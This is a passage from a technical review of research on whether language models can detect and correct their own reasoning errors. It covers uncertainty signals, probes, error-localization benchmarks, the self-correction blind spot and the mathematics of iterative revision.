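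*AUPR* is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted steps that are correct, and recall is the share of correct steps that the threshold accepts. AUPR averages precision as the threshold loosens and recall rises from 0 to 1. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of steps that are correct, about 0.96 here, so entropy's AUPR of 0.968 is hardly better than chance.

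AUPR is also misleading when two models differ in ability. On the hardest problems, entropy had an AUPR of 0.88 for Qwen and 0.17 for the weaker Mistral-7B, but AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.54. The signal was about equally poor in both models, and the AUPRs differed because Mistral had far fewer correct steps.

### What the signals detected

Ma and colleagues tested the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used 250 problems from GSM8k, 500 competition problems (MATH500) and 272 problems at undergraduate or olympiad level (MinervaMATH). Each cell below gives the AUROC for Qwen, Llama and Mistral in that order.

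| Signal | GSM8k | MATH500 | MinervaMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.61, 0.66, 0.68 | 0.58, 0.64, 0.56 | 0.53, 0.56, 0.53 |
| Perplexity | 0.61, 0.66, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.64, 0.56 | 0.53, 0.58, 0.54 |
| Entropy | 0.61, 0.67, 0.72 | 0.58, 0.64, 0.55 | 0.53, 0.57, 0.54 |
| Change in entropy | 0.64, 0.50, 0.57 | 0.54, 0.54, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.48, 0.48 |
| CoE-R | 0.65, 0.64, 0.39 | 0.48, 0.52, 0.45 | 0.52, 0.54, 0.47 |
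| CoE-C | 0.70, 0.72, 0.52 | 0.60, 0.59, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 |

CoE-C was the best signal in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but no signal scored above 0.72 in any combination, or above 0.60 on MinervaMATH. On GSM8k, CoE-R gave Mistral's incorrect steps higher scores than its correct ones, the reverse of the intended order.

To argue that models have some awareness of their errors, the paper first measures the rank correlation between each signal and the reward model's rating. For Qwen, entropy had the highest correlation of the six signals on every dataset, at 0.521 on GSM8k, 0.246 on MATH500 and 0.270 on MinervaMATH. Ma and colleagues conclude that internal signals reflect errors as long as the model can handle the task to some extent. The correlations were much lower for the other two models, at 0.119 for Llama and 0.326 for Mistral on GSM8k, and close to zero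 for both on MinervaMATH.

The correlation of 0.521 is a poor measure of error detection, though. It covers only the steps that the reward model rated as clearly correct or clearly wrong, which on GSM8k were 1,127 correct steps and 17 wrong ones. A signal that ranked all 17 wrong steps last and ordered the rest at random would have a correlation of only about 0.04. The 0.521 must therefore come mostly from agreement between the signal and the reward model about which correct steps are most clearly correct. The AUROCs support this interpretation: for Qwen on GSM8k, entropy had the highest correlation of the six signals but the lowest AUROC, while CoE-C had the highest AUROC and a correlation of 0.04.

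### MIRA, and the effect of position

Ma and colleagues also propose an adjustment called Markovian Intrinsic Reward Adjustment (MIRA). None of the six signals takes later steps into account, but a step that leads to doubtful steps may itself be doubtful. MIRA therefore adds the scores of later steps to each step's own score $s_i$, working backwards from the last step, $N$:

$$Q_i = s_i + \gamma\, Q_{i+1}, \qquad Q_{N+1} = 0$$

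The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. A second formula, the softmax, turns the totals into adjusted scores that sum to 1 over the solution:

$$\hat s_i = \frac{e^{Q_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{Q_j}}$$

MIRA raised AUROC in 37 of 54 combinations of signal, model and dataset. It did so in all 18 combinations on MinervaMATH but only 6 of 18 on GSM8k. With MIRA, entropy's AUROC on GSM8k rose from 0.606 to 0.719 for Qwen, but fell from 0.670 to 0.609 for Llama and from 0.717 to 0.641 for Mistral.

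The order of the steps may explain much of this improvement, though this is the report's own analysis and not the paper's. Suppose a solution has four steps, each with a signal of 0.5, and the discount is 1. The totals $Q_i$ are then 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the adjusted scores are 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102, so MIRA ranks the steps by position alone. If errors tend to come late, that ranking raises AUROC even when the signal is uninformative.

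With a discount of 1, the difference between neighbouring totals is

$$Q_i - Q_{i+1} = s_i.$$

Maximum probability, the two reciprocals and CoE-C are always positive. For these four signals, MIRA must therefore rank every step above the next one in the same solution, whatever the signal's values. The signal can only affect comparisons between steps of different solutions, which AUROC also includes. With the change in entropy, most terms cancel, and from the second step onwards the total is

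$$Q_i = H_{i-1} - H_N.$$

For every step before the last, its own entropy drops out of the score, and greater uncertainty in the previous step raises it.

The paper does not state which discount the experiments used. The adjusted scores in its worked examples match a discount of 1, but they come from a different final formula, the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-Q_i})$. For four equal steps, the sigmoid gives 0.881, 0.818, 0.731 and 0.622, so the scores still fall with position. A smaller discount weakens the effect but does not remove it. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the softmax gives the same steps 0.293, 0.275, 0.243 and 0.189.

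John's journey shows the effect. The reciprocal of perplexity was 4.22 on the wrong last step and 4.49 on the correct second step, so the signal barely distinguished them. After MIRA, the first six steps scored 1.00 and the last scored 0.985, just under the cut-off of 0.987, so it counted as an error. A correct last step with the same signal would have received the same score and also counted as an error, though Ma and colleagues present the result as a success.

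The results for Llama on MinervaMATH fit this explanation. Before the adjustment, the six signals had AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.60. Afterwards, all six were between 0.58 and 0.61, as one would expect if they now shared a component such as position. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four models solve similar problems and found that the step number alone identified incorrect steps with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. That study counted every step after the first error as incorrect, which favours the step number, and the reward model in AutoMeco may label later steps differently. The falls for Llama and Mistral on GSM8k also show that position does not always help. The AutoMeco paper does not report the AUROC of the step number, which is needed as a baseline.

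### How good the labels are

No person checked AutoMeco's labels. To justify them, Ma and colleagues compare the ranking of the six signals based on these labels with a ranking that needs no step labels. The second ranking comes from a best-of-N test, in which the model writes six solutions to each problem and each signal is used to pick the one with the highest average score. A signal ranks higher if it leads to more correct answers.

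The two rankings agreed no better than chance, although the paper calls their consistency reasonable. They put a pair of signals in the same order 48% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The top signal in AutoMeco also ranked first in best-of-N in one of the nine combinations (11%), below the one in six expected by chance. It ranked in the top three in six of the nine, compared with half expected by chance.

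The best-of-N results don't show that the labels are wrong either. A signal that ranks steps well may not be good at choosing between whole solutions, and many of the best-of-N differences were tiny. On MinervaMATH, four of the six signals picked the right answer for Mistral in exactly 1.47% of cases. The labels remain unvalidated. The reward model belongs to the same Qwen family as one of the models under test, so it could mark a wrong step as correct because both models make the same mistake. Theron checked his judge, Claude Opus 5.5, directly. Given the reference solution, it found the exact first error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions that people had already labelled, and it passed 97 of 100 sound ones.

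In Best-of-N selection on GSM8k, using one of the six signals to choose among Qwen's answers gave a correct answer in 54% to 60% of cases. A majority vote, which takes the most common answer among several attempts, got 87%. With MIRA, CoE-R reached 76%, and on MinervaMATH it beat the majority vote by 12.1% to 10.7%, a difference of four problems.

### What trained probes recover

AutoMeco's signals are fixed formulas that need no training, whereas a *linear probe* learns from examples how to weight the numbers in a hidden state and combine them into a probability. HTC combines its 48 features in the same way. If the probe works on new examples, the hidden state contained the information in a simple form.

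Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, used a probe to look for information about a model's errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. They had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. In a separate prompt, they showed the model each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. The model accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

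They then trained a probe to predict which answers the model would reject, using the hidden state at the line break just after the answer. Language models process text from left to right, so this hidden state could not depend on the question that came next. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted rejection with an AUROC of 0.958. The best combination of stated confidence and token probabilities reached 0.715, and token probabilities alone were no better than guessing. When the researchers corrupted the model's information about its answer, putting back the original hidden state at the line break restored its error detection. This suggests that the model uses the information in that hidden state when it judges the answer.

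So when the model finished answering, its hidden state already contained most of its later verdict, and its stated confidence conveyed only part of that verdict. The probe was much weaker at predicting which errors the model could fix. Among wrong answers that the model changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.475 for the other signals.

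Small models show a similar gap on multi-step arithmetic. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) gave four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters chains of two to four calculations and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. A probe distinguished the altered chains from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, while the best token-probability signal reached 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. When asked for their confidence, the models gave only the lowest or the highest rating, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both.

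The probe still could not predict whether a planted error would spoil the final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. That estimate is imprecise, because the models got only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems right and a planted error can only spoil an answer that would have been right. But a second result supports the same conclusion. When the researchers had a model redo the altered calculation, the probe flagged about a third of the chains instead of nearly all of them, yet accuracy did not improve.

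These errors were injected, and each left a contradiction in the text the model processed. The probe kept an AUROC above 0.91 on kinds of error missing from its training, so it does not depend on the particular kind. It may still do worse on natural errors, which may not leave a contradiction.

### Correctness, or the model's opinion of it

A model's opinion of its answer is usually right, so a probe trained to recognise correct answers could learn to recognise answers that the model believes. The two can only be told apart where belief and truth conflict. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sorts answers into four groups:

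| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

If a model works out 14 × 14 as 197 and then confirms the answer, the answer belongs in group C. Let $\mu_A$ be the average hidden state in group A, and so on. The difference between the two groups where belief and truth agree splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mu_A-\mu_D = \underbrace{\tfrac12\left[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\right]}_{\text{model accepts the answer}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\left[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\right]}_{\text{answer is right}}$$

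A probe trained mainly on groups A and D could be detecting either correctness or belief. Its scores on groups B and C can show which, because a probe for correctness should score B higher and a probe for belief should score C higher.

Lu tested this on four models of up to 14 billion parameters, using mathematics problems and questions about film actors. He fitted each probe on one subject and applied it to groups B and C in the other. In all eight tests, a probe fitted only to whether answers were right tended to score wrong answers that the model believed above right answers that it doubted (AUROC 0.567 to 0.874). When he separated the belief and correctness parts, the belief part carried over to the other subject in every test (0.572 to 0.928). The correctness part always fell below chance (0.167 to 0.441), so it tended to score wrong answers above right ones.

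A probe for belief still predicts correctness when the model's belief matches the truth. It fails on mistakes that the model firmly believes, which are the ones a user most needs to catch. A probe trained for a single task might do better. Lu's tests do not show how often belief and truth conflict in ordinary use, because they included only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only answers that it firmly accepted or rejected.

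The objection does not affect the result for Gemma, because Kumaran and colleagues set out to predict the model's own verdict, but it does limit how useful that result is to a user. The probe reveals the verdict earlier and more fully than the stated number does, but by that same verdict the model accepted 68% of the wrong answers.

### Confidence during the reasoning

Theron studied confidence during longer reasoning, which is closer to what an agent does than answering the single-answer trivia questions. Four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they stated how likely that step was to be correct and how likely all the work so far was to be correct. He kept problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, and the judge found 2,017 attempts that contained an error.

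Stated confidence barely changed when the models made errors. At the first error, the models' average confidence in the solution so far ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of any other model's. When only steps with the same number were compared, to remove the effect of position, the AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.561. A harness that abandons a line of reasoning when stated confidence drops would therefore miss nearly all of these errors.

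It is unknown whether the models' internal signals changed at those steps, because Theron did not test token probabilities or hidden states. He did measure how accurate an alarm would have to be to do more good than harm. He overwrote the stated confidence with either 10% or 95%, having told the model to re-examine its work whenever the figure was below 50%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 10% figure produced 15 points more right answers than the 95% figure when the step was wrong, and 5.8 points fewer when the step was sound. If a share $\pi$ of alarms is correct, acting on them helps when

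$$15\pi > 5.8(1-\pi),$$

which requires $\pi$ to be above about 28%. The threshold was 59% for Llama, which gained about as much as Qwen when the step was wrong but lost 22.8 points when it was sound. It was 81% for Mistral, which gained only 2.5 points and lost 11.

AutoMeco's signals score below all of these figures. At the threshold that accepts 95% of Qwen's correct steps on GSM8k, entropy flags 4 wrong steps and about 61 correct ones, so 6% of its flags are right. The best result for that model and dataset, CoE-C with MIRA, flags 16 wrong steps and the same number of correct ones, so 21% of its flags are right. The comparison with the earlier figures is rough, because a stricter threshold might make the flags more reliable, and errors were much more common in the problems that Theron selected. In ordinary work, where only one step in 23 is wrong, even a fairly good signal will raise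 mostly false alarms.

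## Finding one's own mistakes and finding others'

A harness can prompt a model to read the work and point out errors, instead of relying on the model's internal signals. Models are much less likely to correct an error in their own unfinished reply than the same error in a user's message, although reasoning training largely removes this gap. Even current models identify the step that caused a failure in another agent's long trajectory only about half the time.

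### Whether, where and what kind

A reviewer has to judge whether a trajectory contains an error, which step it is in, and what kind of error it is. Suppose an agent has to email every customer whose subscription ends in March:

1. The agent searches the database for subscriptions that end from 1 to 30 March.
2. The database returns 212 customers.
3. The agent writes a reminder.
4. It sends the reminder to all 212 customers.
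5. It reports that it has contacted everyone whose subscription ends in March.

Customers whose subscriptions end on 31 March receive nothing. A model reviewing this trajectory might correctly notice that the report is false but wrongly blame step 5, when the mistake began with the date in step 1. If the agent then rewrote step 5, its report would be accurate, but some customers would still have no reminder. Knowing the kind of error also helps, because a wrong date in a search calls for a new date, whereas a search of the wrong table calls for a different query.

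Benchmarks usually ask for the first error, since later steps often inherit it. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) has models label every step of a tool-using agent's work but scores the first error separately, partly because long trajectories would otherwise dominate the result. ProcessBench, a set of worked mathematics solutions, asks for the first wrong step or a verdict that every step is correct. As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, its score balances missed errors against false alarms. Let $a$ be the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the first wrong step, and $c$ the share of sound solutions that it passes. The score is their harmonic mean:

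$$F_1 = \frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

A model that accepts every solution as correct has $c=1$ and $a=0$, so it scores zero. A model that finds half of the errors and accepts 90% of the correct solutions scores 0.64.

### Easier to fix than to find

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, arithmetic and closing sequences of brackets. People marked the first mistake in solutions to four kinds of puzzle and agreed with each other almost perfectly. A program marked most of the bracket solutions. Some solutions contain a mistake but still end with the right answer. In one, PaLM 2 left out the word "hypochlorite" in its fourth step,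 then listed all four words in the correct order.

GPT-4, the best of five models, identified the first mistake or correctly reported that there was none in 52.9% of cases. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 14.8% at best, and PaLM 2 scored 24.7% on solutions it had written itself.

GPT-4 did best when it judged each step separately. Checking each step finds more mistakes but also raises more false alarms. If a model wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, it rejects $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%, of sound twelve-step solutions.

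Locating a mistake was harder than detecting one. On word sorting, GPT-4 scored 85 out of 100 for judging whether the final answer was wrong, but it located the first mistake in only 44% of cases. The score of 85 is only 7 points more than a model would have got by rejecting every answer, because 85% of the answers were wrong.

Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the location of the first mistake in each of its solutions. The model discarded that step and everything after it, wrote a different step, and continued from there. To measure how much a second attempt alone would help, they also had it restart from a random step. The table shows the share of wrong answers that became right.

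| Puzzle | Restart at the mistake | Restart at a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Knowing the location of an error raised accuracy by 7 to 24 percentage points. This supports the conclusion that poor error detection limited self-correction, as it did in Foresight-SWE, where coding agents could repair most defects once someone described them. But saying that models can correct errors once they know the location somewhat overstates the result, since more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong in every type of puzzle.

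The locations came from labels that a working agent would not have. A small PaLM 2 model, trained on four types of puzzle and tested on the fifth, found mistakes better than the large model in four of the five tests. Its accuracy was 38% at best, and the researchers estimated that this kind of correction needs about 60% to 70% accuracy to work well.

These are results for models from 2023. *GPRM* (2026) lists GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with an $F_1$ of 61.9% on ProcessBench. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had trouble locating the first wrong step in students' solutions even when they could see a correct solution. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better as the judge in Theron's study, where its results with a reference solution correspond to an $F_1$ of about 91%. Theron used a different set of solutions, so progress may not account for the whole gap between 61.9% and 91%.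 Still, the best current models can clearly locate most errors in short mathematical solutions.

### The step that sank the run

Agent trajectories are harder to diagnose because a run may involve several components, such as a planner, a web browser and a checker, and many imperfect steps do no lasting harm. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs by three agent systems. For each run, the model being tested has to name the component responsible and the *decisive step*, the earliest point at which failure became inevitable.

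The decisive step can come after the first mistake. If one component invents a fact and a later fact-checking component misses it, the checker's step gets the label, because the system could have recovered until then. In the email example, step 1 would no longer be decisive if the harness included a checker that was supposed to compare the search dates with the request.

When given the correct answer to the original task, the benchmark's default method, an agent that can search the trajectory, identified the right component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. When the method could also re-run the system from suspected steps, it identified the right step in 33.3% of runs. Without the correct answer, the default method identified the right step in 26.1% of runs.

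How well a reviewer can locate a mistake depends heavily on how complete the record is. When Chen, Wang and colleagues removed the system description and each component's inputs, leaving only the components' outputs, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. If the reviewer cannot see a bad instruction, a component that followed it correctly can appear to be the source of the error.

Some of the remaining failures may reflect uncertain labels, since no model can be expected to match the final label every time if experts disagree about which step was decisive. The experts who labelled TraceElephant reached an agreement of 0.64 on the decisive step before they discussed the uncertain cases, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The people who labelled the puzzles for Tyen and colleagues reached at least 0.979.

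*CatchBench* (2026) includes newer models. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45.2% of failed runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence.

The position of a step is a clue here too, as with errors in mathematics. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports a method's gain over a guess based on position alone. In *CatchBench*, the best method that used only the structure of a run, without a language model, scored 21.1%. GPT-5.5 scored more than twice that, so it must have used the content of the steps.

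Better search also helps. *FALAT* (2026), which traces which steps depend on others, found the decisive step in 46.0% of automatically generated trajectories and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model working alone, found it in 38.8% and 18.9%.

Every run in these tests had failed, so the tests measure only how well a model can locate a mistake. When a model reviews ordinary work, it must first notice that something went wrong.

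### The same error in two places

The trajectory tests mostly have one model diagnose another's work, so they cannot show whether a model would do worse at diagnosing its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compares the two directly by planting the same error in different parts of a conversation. In one condition, he writes the error into the model's reply and lets the model continue as if it had written the error. In the other, he puts the same text in the user's message, after the question, and the model begins a new reply.

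One question asks for 1 + 1, and the planted text gives the answer as 3. When this stood in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it. When it stood in the user's message, the model objected and gave the answer as 2. The model evidently knew the answer both times. Tsui calls the gap the *self-correction blind spot* and measures it as

$$B = 1-\frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}.$$

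A value of 0 means the model recovers equally often wherever the error appears, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply but sometimes recovers from the same error in the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 1.9% of school mathematics problems when the error was in its own reply and 65.2% when it was in the user's message. Its blind spot was therefore $1-0.019/0.652$, or 97%.

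Because $B$ is a ratio, it can be high even when a model rarely corrects anything. On harder problems, Llama recovered from 2.0% of errors in its own reply and 18.1% of those in the user's message. That gives a blind spot of 89%, although Llama left more than 80% of the errors uncorrected in both cases.

Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training on three sets of errors: trivial questions with wrong answers, school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and harder mathematics solutions in which a language model had made a genuine mistake. The table shows how often, on average, the models reached the right answer.

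| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's own reply | In its own reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, but models varied widely. After an error in its own reply to a trivial question, Llama 4 Scout recovered 97.6% of the time, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered 0.4% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, two closed models that could be tested this way, had average blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. Four of the open models also averaged a blind spot of 62.8% on two of the puzzle types that Tyen and colleagues had used, so the effect is not limited to mathematics.

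### What one word can do

Tsui tried adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply (last column of the table). This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training or information about where the error was. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

The models could therefore correct most of these errors but did not start checking. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the test does not penalize a model that abandons every answer after "Wait", and it cannot measure how often the word would lead a model to drop a right answer. The losses Theron measured when models re-examined sound steps suggest that this harm could be substantial.

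Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in supervised fine-tuning examples. The median count was zero in five ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large ones written by reasoning models. When he fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two, its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model then recovered from 36.3% of the errors in its own replies to school problems, up from 1.9%.

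Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning that they recovered slightly more often from their own errors than from others' errors. DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer after 90.8% of the errors in its own replies, compared with 56.7% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. Adding "Wait" brought V3 to 90.2%. Most frontier models now reason before they answer, so the 64.5% average is a poor guide to how they behave.

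The gap might also depend less on who wrote the error than the name "blind spot" suggests, and more on where the error appears. An error in the user's message comes just before a new reply, where the model would naturally respond to it, while an error in the model's own reply comes in the middle of an answer, without any prompt to check it. Tsui could not vary authorship and position separately, and he limits his claim to the effect of the text's role in the conversation.

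He did show that the role matters inside the model. For each error, he recorded the model's hidden state with the error in the user's message and in the model's own reply, then averaged the difference across errors. When he subtracted this average from the hidden state while Llama processed errors in its own replies, its accuracy on school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, still far below the 65.2% for errors in the user's message. A random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the hidden state in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

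### Errors the model really made

A model might never have written the planted error itself. It may go along with an obvious slip because the text looks finished, which reveals little about how it treats its own mistaken beliefs. Planting still makes the comparison possible, because it holds the error constant and shows that the model knows enough to correct it.

Tsui replied to the objection with a test on natural errors. He took wrong answers that three small models (Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) had given to mathematical and factual questions, then put each answer in a user's message to the model that had produced it. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these answers, depending on the model and the source of the questions.

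The models' accuracy on their own output is zero by construction, because Tsui selected only answers that they had left wrong. The formula would give a blind spot of 100% if a model corrected even one of these answers in the user's message, so he does not apply it here. He treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch.

The figures show that the models could sometimes get these questions right, but not that moving the error made the difference. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly in 10% of attempts, regardless of where an earlier answer appears. If a researcher has it retry only the questions it got wrong, it will get about 10% right, which looks like the effect Tsui reports even though this model has no blind spot. A fairer comparison would also give the model the same questions again without the wrong answers, or show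 it the wrong answers in its own earlier reply and ask it to check them.

When errors were presented as the user's, which favours correction, Llama corrected 65.2% of the planted errors in school problems but only 9.9% of its own errors from ProcessBench. A lower figure was expected for ProcessBench, because its questions include much harder ones and Llama had already failed all of those used. Even so, the larger problem with natural errors for small models seems to be that they cannot recognise or fix them at all.

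### Mistakes with tools

*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to tool use. Its benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, contains 968 dialogues in ten domains with 88 tools. The researchers planted errors in both the user's and the assistant's turns. In the critique task, a model diagnoses the errors in someone else's dialogue. In the self-reflection task, it has to detect and repair tool-use mistakes in its own earlier turns. The benchmark scores detection, error type, correction and explanation separately.

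The 12 models reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's. They also did much worse at self-reflection than at critique. These results fit Tsui's, but the mistakes were again planted, and part of the gap may arise because self-reflection is harder, since it requires models to correct a mistake as well as diagnose it.

### Review in a fresh session

If errors are harder for a model to see in the conversation where it did the work, a user could give the finished work to the same model in a new conversation. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days.

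Song compared four kinds of review. In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Review | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| New session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
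| Same session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The new session scored significantly higher than a second review in the original session ($p=0.004$), but not significantly higher than a single review there ($p=0.26$). The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over both, based on the first of three runs, in which the new session scored 37.2% and the single review 25.7%. In the second run, the single review scored higher, at 28.6% to 25.0%. Song later excluded the third run of the single review because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, so they may not have been the model's own output. With that run included, the new session's advantage over the single review would have been significant ($p=0.043$).

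Even the advantage over a second review could be due to language. The work was in Korean, and the model reviewed it in Korean in the original session but in English in the new ones. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered its score, because the software compared its findings with Korean descriptions of the planted errors. The software would also count a real fault that Song had not planted as a false alarm, which makes the precision figures hard to interpret.

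It is surprising, if models are blind to errors in their own output, that a first review in the old session found about as many errors as a review in a new one. One difference from Tsui's test is that Song asked the model to review its work, while Tsui let it continue writing. The small test by Kaddour and colleagues also asked explicitly for a judgement, and GPT and Gemini did not favour their own patches there either. Asking a model to check may therefore remove much of the disadvantage of reviewing its own work, but it does not make the check thorough. In Song's experiment, the model found about 1.4 of the five planted errors per piece of work in both sessions.

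## When self-correction raises accuracy and when it lowers it

A model that revises its answers will correct some mistakes and make some correct answers wrong. In studies from 2023 and 2024, models that revised using only their own judgement mostly lost accuracy or gained about one percentage point. They did better when something outside the model showed which answers were wrong, or when they had been trained to revise.

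### The break-even point

Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly and then reconsiders every answer. Let $k$ be the chance that it keeps a right answer and $c$ the chance that it corrects a wrong one. Its new accuracy is

$$a' = ak + (1-a)c.$$

With $a = 0.80$ and $k = 0.95$, the model spoils 4 answers in every 100. If it corrects 15% of its 20 wrong answers, it gains 3 and ends at 79%. If it corrects 25%, it gains 5 and ends at 81%. It breaks even when the gains equal the losses, which happens at

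$$c = \frac{a(1-k)}{1-a},$$

or 20% in this example.

A more accurate model has more right answers to lose during self-correction and fewer wrong ones to fix. A model that starts at 95% accuracy and keeps 95% of its right answers must correct 95% of its mistakes to maintain that accuracy. The same review prompt can therefore raise a weak model's accuracy and lower a strong one's.

### Repeated rounds

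If $k$ and $c$ stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches the level that another round would leave unchanged. Setting $a' = a$ gives

$$a^* = \frac{c}{1-k+c}.$$

With $k = 0.95$, this limit is 75% for $c = 0.15$ and 83% for $c = 0.25$. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by $k-c$, so after $t$ rounds

$$a_t = a^* + (k-c)^t\,(a_0 - a^*).$$

In the first case, accuracy goes from 80% to 79%, 78.2% and 77.6%. The starting accuracy has no effect on the limit.

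Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equations and tested them on eight models, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4 Turbo. They estimated $k$ and $c$ from a single round, then had the models revise for five rounds by asking each question again. The predicted and measured curves matched closely. When they set Llama's starting accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, it ended up at the same level each time. The prompt "Are you sure?" lowered Llama's final level below its initial accuracy on school mathematics, so every round reduced accuracy.

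The theory also implies that a model that never spoils a right answer ($k=1$) will eventually reach 100%, however small $c$ is, as long as $c$ stays constant. But $c$ can fall if some questions are beyond the model's ability. Suppose that in each round the model has a 40% chance of correcting each of half its initial wrong answers and no chance of correcting the others. Then $c$ is 20% in the first round, 15% in the second and eventually close to zero, because more and more of the remaining wrong answers are ones the model can't correct. Yang and colleagues found $k$ and $c$ nearly constant for Llama, and saw accuracy climb towards 100% when they protected its right answers. On a test with many questions beyond the model's ability, accuracy would level off sooner.

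### Two algorithms

Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from 2023, are often cited together as evidence that models can correct themselves, but they give the model very different information. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, use one model throughout:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. With a second prompt, the same model criticises the answer.
3. With a third prompt, it rewrites the answer, with all its earlier answers and criticisms in view.
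4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the criticism meets a stopping condition, for at most four rounds.

In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to $N$ in a loop. The model criticizes the loop as slow, suggests the formula $N(N+1)/2$, and rewrites the program to use it. The prompts contain examples of useful criticism, but the model gets no information about whether this answer is right.

In a dialogue task, evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised replies to its original ones by 74.6% to 25.4%. In mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, revision raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1% and left GPT-3.5's at 64.1%. Madaan and colleagues trace the small gains in mathematics to poor error detection, since ChatGPT's feedback on mathematical answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. A model that approves nearly everything has a $k$ close to 1 and a $c$ close to 0. The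 gain in mathematics exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, designed their method for agents that can attempt the same task again:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt.
3. If the attempt failed, a model reads the trajectory and the verdict, and writes a short reflection on what went wrong.
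4. The agent starts again from the beginning, with up to three recent reflections in its context.

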